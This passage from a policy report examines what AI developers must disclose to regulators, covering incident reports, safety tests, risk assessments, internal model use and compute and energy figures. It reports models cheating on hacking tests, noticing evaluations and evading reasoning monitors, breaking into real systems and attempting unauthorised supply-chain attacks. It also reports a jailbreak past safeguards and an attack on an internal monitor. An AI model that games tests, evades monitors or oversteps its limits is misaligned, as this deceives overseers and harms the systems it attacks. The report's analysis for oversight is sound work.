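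Companies also filed reports late or left out facts. In October 2023 a self-driving taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian after another car had thrown her into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and later agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million. In a separate criminal case it admitted filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because some of its crash reports had arrived months after the deadline.

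NHTSA reduced the reporting duty in June 2025. It extended the one-day deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing. It also exempted minor self-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. Officials said they wanted to focus on critical safety information, but they may have had other motives too. Reuters had reported in December 2024 that Donald Trump's transition team wanted to scrap the requirement, which Tesla disliked, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was then a close adviser to Trump. Still, the agency kept requiring reports of deaths, hospital cases and airbag deployments. A regulator with four years of data can judge which reports it needs much better than a legislature can beforehand.

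### Silence and delay

A company that fears liability may decide not to report an incident, especially if it expects no one to notice. Since 2020 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, has required companies to report serious chemical releases, but it took at least four years to impose a penalty under the rule. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric paid that first penalty, $45,273 for failing to report an injury from June 2023, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board announces 'first-ever enforcement action' on reporting rule*. That is a small sum for a large utility, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a leading AI laboratory. The main deterrent is probably the risk of exposure by someone else, as happened with Hugging Face and the German website.

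Reports can also arrive too late to stop an incident. No deadline in the existing laws would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Even New York's 72 hours is a long time when software can attack a company overnight. But stopping an incident is seldom the main use of a report. Officials can use it to warn the next victim and tell other laboratories which weakness to look for, and lawmakers can use it to write a rule. A delay of five days does little harm to those uses, but a delay of several months, as with the German website, does a lot.

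### The grade

Information about incidents is graded "acted on", the top grade. Newsom would probably not have revived the kill switch in September without the summer's disclosures, and the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic follow-up questions about the disclosed incidents.

The legal duties to report incidents rate only "worked elsewhere", because no authority is known to have acted on a report that an AI law required. The comparison with car-crash reporting is closest for the AI Office, whose enforcement powers resemble NHTSA's. It is weaker for California, because the office that receives reports can do little except pass them on, and the definition of an incident left out every case that led the governor to act.

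## Do reported safety tests and risk assessments inform decisions?

Incident reports reach an authority after something has gone wrong. Developers' safety test results, risk assessments and accounts of how they use models internally could help officials act earlier. In June 2026 the US government restricted two models because of a test finding, but that finding did not come from mandatory reporting.

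| Item | Decision it could inform | Who could take the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Restrict a model's sale or export, or test the model further | The AI Office; the US Commerce Department for exports |
| Risk assessment and safety framework | Order stronger safeguards, or penalise a company that breaks its own commitments | The AI Office; California's attorney general for broken commitments |
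| Use inside the company | Demand more evidence, or test the models that do the work | The AI Office, at least for models that are also on sale |

### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

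The government did not publish the letter, but official sources confirm it. The Office of Rep. Liccardo questioned Lutnick about the licence requirement in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Lutnick referred to "the controls in the June 12 letter" in a post withdrawing them, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In the letter, he cited export-control laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on the text carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

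The Commerce Department has sent similar private letters to companies that export chips to China, as Just Security notes. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order departed from Commerce's long-held view that using software over the internet is not an export, and that Commerce had never before demanded a licence for every foreigner regardless of country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order.

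The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5.

If Anthropic is right, Amazon found a real gap in the safeguards, but exploiting it gave an attacker nothing that weaker models did not already offer, so the finding would have been of little use for making decisions. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, although others could repeat the comparison fairly easily. The government may also have had reasons it did not disclose.

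Officials already had a good deal of test evidence about Fable 5 when the US government ordered access to it suspended. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the launch. None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. One narrow finding then outweighed this evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision had no interagency review and needed none, S&P Global (2026) reports. It is therefore unclear whether the officials who had tested the safeguards had any say in the decision.

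Testing also helped to end the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls four days later.

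Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that, also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Mayer Brown describes a developer, unnamed but evidently OpenAI, that said it had shown the government what its new models could do and had limited the launch at the government's request. What the developer showed the government seems to have shaped the release before it happened. But two weeks after the Fable order, officials might have asked for a limited launch whatever they saw.

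Neither company had a duty to report. Amazon's researchers were testing a competitor's model, and OpenAI gave its preview under an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary cooperation. Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. It also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

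### What a test has to tell a regulator

In the EU, where developers of the most capable models must test them, the same evidence raises a question of proportionality. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) examines how much testing a regulator may lawfully require, and applies the three stages of the proportionality test to a single evaluation. Several of its authors, including both lead authors, work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

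To be suitable, an evaluation must give a minimum amount of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria:

- It is realistic, so a hacking test includes the noise and missing information that a real attacker would face.
- It is sensitive enough to register meaningful changes in performance, which rules out tests that every model passes or every model fails.
- It is specific to the risk in question, for example by testing a skill that an attack would need.
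- It is rigorous, meaning that it follows the standards of measurement science.

These criteria are more demanding than the General Court was about Amazon's advertising register. They also show what was wrong with the evidence against Fable 5. The task was specific to hacking, but if Haiku 4.5 could also do it, the task was not sensitive, and Fable 5's success could not show that it was unusually dangerous.

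A test passes the necessity stage if the regulator could not learn as much from a less burdensome one. Burden includes the money, time and computing power a test needs, and how intrusive it is, for instance whether it requires access to sensitive parts of the model. It is harder to compare how much the regulator would learn from two tests, because one may be more realistic and the other more precise. Where the evidence doesn't settle the comparison, the regulator has to use judgment.

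Balancing then determines how far to go. The burden on the developer should rise with the estimated risk and the uncertainty about it, and should take the developer's size into account. That burden should count for less where the developer caused the difficulty. For example, a company that chose its own launch date and left one week for testing would have little ground to complain that the tests were rushed.

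In practice this means testing in tiers, which the Code of Practice already provides for. The developer begins with cheap tests. If the model clearly fails them, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, and testing can stop. If it passes, or the result is unclear, harder tests follow until the evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software:

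| Test | What the model has to do | Burden | What a result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted flaws after being shown the relevant code | Low | Failure is reassuring; success is only a weak sign of danger |
| BountyBench | Work under conditions close to those of security professionals | Higher, because testers must set up several systems | Shows at which stage a model fails |
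| CyberGym | Find and exploit a large, varied set of flaws from start to finish | Apparently the highest | Gives the most realistic and statistically reliable estimate |

Each of the three tests gives some information that neither of the others can give with fewer resources, so any of them could be necessary, depending on the model.

Mougan and colleagues recommend that researchers who build evaluations document how much each one reveals and costs. They want research on the minimum a test must reveal, on when two tests count as equally effective, and on how to make good tests cheaper. They offer no thresholds and accept that the final choice will remain a value judgment.

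Tiering probably saves little for the leading models, which can now complete the tasks in most cheap hacking tests. It would save much more for the developer of an ordinary model just above 10^25 operations. The paper also does not cover the regulator's decision. A test can meet all four criteria and still have no decision value, so a regulator that wanted to justify a demanding test would have to say what it would do with a bad result.

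### Why a developer's own results can mislead

Companies choose which tests to report. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra* on the company blog noze. OpenAI reported both figures, but a developer could have published only the 39% without making a false statement, and given officials a very different picture of the model.

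Outside evaluations can also mislead when only some results are reported. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the security firm's easy challenges and 39% of its hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the "elite" challenges, so a reader who saw only that result would miss the improvement.

Testers can also fail to draw out what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, let Claude Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt at attacking a simulated network. The model was still making progress near the limit. A developer that stopped much earlier would honestly report a lower score. The developer has little reason to keep going, since testing takes time and computing power and a low score is convenient.

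Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra found more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, its good score is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. A test may also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. During the summer, Anthropic's models broke into real systems after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, and they might have been more careful otherwise.

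Cheating also distorts scores. The AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have. The shortcut also shows that the model will sometimes break rules, which may matter more to an official than the score.

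An official who receives only a test score can't tell whether it is too high or too low. A reporting duty would be more useful if it required developers to disclose the test conditions: how many attempts the model had, what limits applied, which planned tests the developer left out, and whether the model seemed to notice it was being tested. These are facts about the developer's own conduct, so in the United States, requiring them would also be easier to defend against a compelled-speech challenge than requiring a conclusion about risk.

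The lack of agreed methods is harder to fix. In its comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that there is no agreed way to evaluate a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or its tendency to escape control. The framework would leave CAISI to develop the methods later with the companies whose models it would evaluate.

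### Tests run by public bodies

A government that tests models itself can choose the test, the conditions and how much effort to put in. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had security specialists review the design, and deliberately left no way in. The institute reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

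The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and with nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore indicate what an attacker could do after stealing a model or defeating its safeguards. They don't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company.

Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had similarly said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its framework. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The British result supported OpenAI's judgment and gave officials evidence that did not come from the company selling the model.

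Public testers also look for things that capability scores don't measure. In September the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. OpenAI's safety overview describes the model as much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true, because a model may refuse users' harmful requests and still take harmful steps without being asked.

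Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). It had already issued international warnings after the institute measured large gains in April (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). Such warnings can reduce harm because companies patch faster when they believe the threat is real. The response to the December results did not affect the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was already on sale.

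All this testing depends on the developers' cooperation. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026). In September, the Washington advocacy group joined others in asking the Senate to require independent audits, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

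Two proposals in Congress would go further. The American AI Security Act, introduced that month, would give the National Security Agency full access to powerful models before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That power would make every test result more useful for decisions, because officials could act on a bad one without stretching export law.

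Test results as a category are graded "acted on" because the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 over one finding and lifted the restriction after testing the repair. The grade does not reflect whether the original restriction was wise.

A legal duty to report test results is still untried. The AI Office has not announced any decision based on the results that signatories of the Code of Practice send it. Medicines regulators do rely on companies' trial results, but they have to approve each drug before anyone can sell it. The AI Office has no similar approval step that requires it to read the results it receives.

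### Risk assessments and safety frameworks

A test result may show that a model can write working exploits. A risk assessment adds the developer's view of how likely people are to misuse this ability and whether the safeguards are good enough. The safety framework sets out in advance what the developer will do at each level of danger.

A framework makes a test result easier to act on because it sets out what the developer has promised to do in response. Once OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level in its framework, officials could look up OpenAI's commitments for that level and ask whether it had met them.

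The obvious weakness is that the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the outcome. It can set a threshold too high or describe a safeguard too generously. The Fable 5 case shows what happens when there is no shared scale. Anthropic says that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on four points:

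1. How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
2. How many kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
4. How easily can people find it?

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first point. Such a scale would have given Lutnick a reason to wait for a comparison with other models before he acted. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it will be used to judge, so a regulator would be wise to check the scale against its own cases.

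Bank regulators have acted on similar reports. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest American banks have had to file "living wills", plans that show how they could fail without a public rescue. Like AI risk assessments, these are long documents in which a company describes its own risks. In 2014 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told eleven banks that their plans had serious shortcomings. In 2016 the agencies rejected the plans of five large banks, and when Wells Fargo failed to fix its plan in time, they restricted its expansion.

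The regulators started without a detailed standard and developed one by reading several rounds of plans, which weakens the argument that risk assessments are useless until scientists agree on methods. They also had expert staff and the power to reject a plan.

The AI Office is in a broadly similar position, since it also supervises a few large companies and can order corrective measures. Risk assessments filed with it are therefore graded "worked elsewhere", provided it has enough people to read them closely. Risk assessments in California are graded only "untried", because the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its published framework but SB 53 gives nobody the power to reject a weak framework.

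### Models that work inside the company

Laboratories increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for new models. A model that is faulty or works against its developer could sabotage safety research or introduce flaws into the models it helps build, and nobody outside the laboratory would see it. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of these risks, and New York's RAISE Act will require them too, but neither law specifies what a summary should include about how the company uses its models.

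*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to fill this gap. Its proposal covers every model that does "privileged" work, meaning work that shapes the company's research or core systems, even if customers can also buy the model. Earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. The wider definition fits European law better, because the AI Act's research exemption is a much weaker defence for a model already on sale.

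They list questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and would start with four that they think cost companies little:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees one?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

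The public would get a general summary. Regulators such as the AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services, or trusted evaluators such as METR, would get the details in confidence. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If little had changed, the report could largely confirm the previous one.

The question about human review comes closest to informing a decision. If the share of changes reviewed by humans fell from 80% to 10% in a quarter, the AI Office would have good reason to ask what had replaced the reviewers and to test the monitoring. A list of safeguards is less likely to prompt action, because it will probably change little from one report to the next.

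Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator without access to the models would struggle to check companies' answers. They think companies have little reason to lie, because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems optimistic if only officials see the report, unless someone eventually audits it. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate the cost of reporting, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the first report.

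Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed in August that developers send the federal government confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has taken over their research and development. The reports would centre on figures that an auditor could verify and on the state of human oversight, and companies would report any material change within four business days. This timetable resembles the one in American securities law, under which listed companies report every quarter and disclose most major events within four business days. The group's framework on the subject drew wider attention in October, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

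The group also suggests using the information to decide when to revise safety standards. It wants the federal government to set binding standards, and it fears that automated research could advance faster than officials can revise them. If automation rose sharply, officials would know to start the next revision early. This use of the information depends on Congress also adopting the standards.

Whoever receives the reports must also be able to understand them. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, recommends transparency rules for automated research and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. California's emergency office is a worse recipient than CAISI because it can do little except pass reports on.

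Information about internal use is graded "untried". The AI Office could use it to decide which laboratory to examine, but there is no public sign that it or California has done so. The most encouraging evidence comes from a voluntary exercise, described by Charnock and colleagues, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. He needed access to the system to find them, so a regulator should use quarterly summaries mainly to decide where to send testers like him.

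## What can a regulator do with figures on computing power and energy?

The EU's documentation file includes the computation used to train a model and the electricity that training consumed, each of which a company can easily report as a single number. Whether these figures are useful depends on what an official would do differently if they were higher or lower.

### Counting the operations

In the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training computation. A developer can start from the hardware:

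C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the seconds they ran, H each chip's theoretical top speed and U the share of that speed they reached on average. Or it can start from the model. For many language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trained on. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

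Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, to try both formulas. The second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta also reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which have a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At that speed they would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, almost three times as many. The chips evidently reached about a third of their top speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. A regulator who knew the chips and the hours but misjudged the utilisation could put this model on either side of the American threshold.

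The Commission accepts any method whose result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used slightly more than 10^25.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the data is public. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it distils into a smaller one. Suppose a laboratory spends 5 × 10^25 operations on a large model that it never sells, then distils it into a small one using 3 × 10^24. The small model falls below the European threshold, although much of its ability comes from the large one.

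### Why lawmakers chose it

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the usual reasons for basing thresholds on training computation. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. The amount also tracks the cost of training, so the rules fall on companies that can afford them. The Commission estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions.

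Timing is the strongest of these reasons. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that officials often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, and by then someone may have stolen it. A test result is better evidence of danger, but it doesn't exist yet when a government wants a laboratory to start taking precautions.

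Laws use figures on computing power in two ways, and each needs its own justification. They can set a threshold that triggers duties such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, or they can require companies to report the amount itself to an authority. The EU does both, while the American states use the figure only as a trigger. A trigger can be useful even if nobody looks at the number again.

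### What the threshold misses

A good reporting threshold would cover the dangerous models and few others. There is now a lot of evidence that thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations used in training do neither very well.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace held, an ability that took 10^25 operations in December 2023, when EU lawmakers agreed on that figure as the threshold, would take about 4 × 10^23 today. An early example is V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's figures, about 37 billion of the model's parameters are active for each token and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU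 threshold. DeepSeek built its R1 reasoning model on V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

OpenAI's o1 model weakened the case for thresholds. When legislators first proposed them, about 99% of a model's training computation went into pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. OpenAI improved o1 mainly with reinforcement learning after that stage. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 observers put the share of computation used after pretraining at 10% to 20%. Both the EU and the American states count this later training, but an operation used there can add more ability than one used in pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ widely in ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, an older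 and generally weaker model.

Neither law counts the computation a model uses after it is deployed. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they run for longer, as Claude Mythos Preview did in the British hacking tests. A company can also run hundreds of small models side by side on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such a system is safer than a single large model merely because each small model took less computation to train.

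The threshold also catches models that few people would worry about. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. Raising the threshold would remove ordinary large models from the upper tier but let more small, capable ones escape it, so no single threshold can fix both errors.

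European law has a partial remedy, because the AI Office can place a smaller model in the upper tier based on its abilities or number of users. But the Commission put off work on the detailed criteria for doing so, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). The Commission did intend to review the compute threshold this year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

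*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that lawmakers should not use training computation alone. It added two objections to those above: models that handle different media, such as text and video, need very different amounts of computation, and the figure ignores how many people use a model. The report said that if lawmakers use the measure at all, it works best as a low-cost first filter to find companies worth a closer look. Erben and colleagues rate the measure more highly but reach a similar conclusion. They would use it to identify the ten to twenty most advanced models and would adjust the threshold regularly so that it continues to cover only that many.

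California's legislature took only part of this advice. SB 53 has no second test that would cover a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office soon after writing, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School would base regulation on the company rather than the model. They suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general AI. The duties would then apply to all of the company's frontier AI work.

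Their best argument is that many of the dangers aren't tied to any one model. A laboratory might let a spy steal a powerful training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its monitoring, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. A rule based on a model's computation addresses these failures only indirectly.

A company-based rule would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Laboratories update, combine and fine-tune their models all the time, so if each new model triggered a report, somebody would have to decide which updates qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to cause one.

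They also list questions that any definition of training computation must answer. One is whether a developer should count a training run twice if it crashes and restarts. Another is whether all the later work of a model that keeps learning after release counts as training. The Commission's guidelines, published eleven days after their paper, settle some of these questions, such as how to treat synthetic data. But the guidelines also let developers leave out computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". As AI systems do more of the research, developers will need to know whether this exclusion also covers lessons learnt by a model. California's statute mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so the same model could have a lower total under the statute than under the guidelines.

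A spending test also has gaps. Companies might split their research among subsidiaries, although courts have long experience with that tactic and very few companies could try it. The more serious problem, which Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less. The California Report makes the same point, using DeepSeek as an example, and warns that generic measures of company size can also cover big firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude those firms, but it would still miss the low-spending developers.

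Reporting duties could instead be triggered by a model's dangerous abilities. The Center for Data Innovation wanted the Commerce Department to do roughly this in 2024, and AI companies asked the Commission for an ability-based option in 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would reward developers for not testing, since a developer that never tests whether its model can help with biological weapons would never discover that the law applies to it. A trigger based on computing power doesn't create this incentive, because a company that spends tens of millions on chips will know roughly how much computing power it bought.

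The American states combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A spending threshold would be better than the revenue one, because it would apply the heavier duties even to a laboratory that raises billions from investors and sells nothing.

### What a filed figure adds to an outside estimate

Epoch AI already publishes estimates of training computation, based on whatever information is public, such as the number of chips, the training time or a model's benchmark scores. Because these estimates are free to read, a regulator needs a reason to make companies report their own figures.

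One reason to require developers to file the figure is that it would be more accurate than an outside estimate, though accuracy matters only near a threshold. Suppose Epoch puts a model at 5 × 10^25 operations and could be wrong by a factor of three either way. The true figure then lies between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. In Europe the model is in the upper tier anywhere in that range, so a filed figure wouldn't change its status. In the American states it could fall on either side of the threshold. Most of the models that CSIS counted lie between the European and American thresholds, where an outside estimate is most likely to leave an American official unsure of a model's status, yet the American states don't ask for the figure.

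The California Report warns about laws that let each company decide for itself whether they apply. It cites New York City's rule on hiring software, under which very few employers published the audits the city expected. It was unclear whether the rest were breaking the law or exempt from it. A state that received computation figures from every large developer, including those just below 10^26, could at least question those whose coverage was in doubt.

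Outside estimates are also incomplete. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a second-hand and rather weak source, puts the number of models above 10^25 at more than 30, while CSIS found about eighteen in Epoch's data from the same month. They may have counted different things, but the Commission would be reviewing its threshold on poor information if it relied on such counts. To set a threshold that covers the top ten to twenty models, it needs to know how much computation each of the top forty used. Of the Commission's decisions, this is the one that the filed amounts, as opposed to the yes-or-no notifications, could most clearly improve.

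The AI Office can also test whether a company's answers are consistent. The Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the total number of operations and the number of days each type of chip ran. An official can put the parameters and training data into the six-times formula and the running times into the hardware formula, then compare both results with the declared total. For Llama 3.1, the two formulas agree if the chips ran at about 34% of top speed, which is plausible. If another company's figures implied 90%, the official would have good reason to ask whether it had counted everything.

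Comparing the reported figures with one another catches mistakes better than lies, because a company that wanted to mislead could adjust them all together. Records from the firm that rented out the chips would be stronger evidence. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. Neither check relies on the developer's own reports, but no law requires either of them.

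### What Europe asks about energy

Annex XI of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". According to the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a provider that doesn't know the consumption may estimate it from the computation used. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* notes that the duty falls on the developer, not on businesses that use the model.

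The form narrows the item further to the energy used in training, reported in megawatt-hours to two significant figures, although the Act refers to the model's energy consumption in general. For the model's use after training, the developer reports the number of operations needed to complete a sample task of its choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens. If the owner of the chips won't share the necessary data, the developer can enter "N/A" and say what was missing.

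Few people may see these figures. The AI Office and national authorities get the energy figure only if the AI Office requests it. National authorities see the computation figure only to the nearest power of ten. Companies that build products on the model get neither figure. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of that part of the Code, adds that a request may cover only items "strictly necessary" for the authority's tasks at the time, and recipients must keep the answers confidential.

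There is no official method for calculating the energy figure. The Act lets the Commission adopt one, but Bertuzzi reports that the Commission made this a lower priority for 2026. It has instead commissioned a study, and in April it asked AI developers to contribute by 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* says the study covers training and everyday use and may lead to an energy label for AI. One aim, the trade publication Enlit reports, was to find out whether companies can get the necessary data. Until there is an official method, two companies can correctly apply their own methods to identical training runs and report different numbers.

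### From operations to megawatt-hours

An official who knows the computation can estimate the electricity:

energy = C ÷ (H × U) × power per chip × overhead

Dividing the number of operations by the speed each chip achieves in practice gives the total running time across all the chips. Multiplying that time by the power that each chip and its share of the server draw gives the electricity the machines use. The overhead accounts for cooling and power losses. The table applies this calculation to three generations of Nvidia chips. The speeds are approximate 16-bit figures, and the utilisation and overhead are assumptions.

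| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed, operations per second | 0.31 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Share of top speed achieved | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 0.8 kW | 1.3 kW | 1.8 kW |
| Overhead | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Electricity for 10^25 operations | 31,000 MWh | 12,400 MWh | 4,400 MWh |
| Electricity for 10^26 operations | 310,000 MWh | 124,000 MWh | 44,000 MWh |

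The middle estimate of the electricity needed for 10^25 operations is about what 1,200 American homes use in a year, and the highest estimate is seven times the lowest. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so that ratio doubles if the newest chips work with less precise 8-bit numbers, which they process about twice as fast.

### Energy as a check on declared computation

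The main safety argument for energy figures is that electricity use is hard to hide, so it might reveal that a laboratory had understated its training computation.

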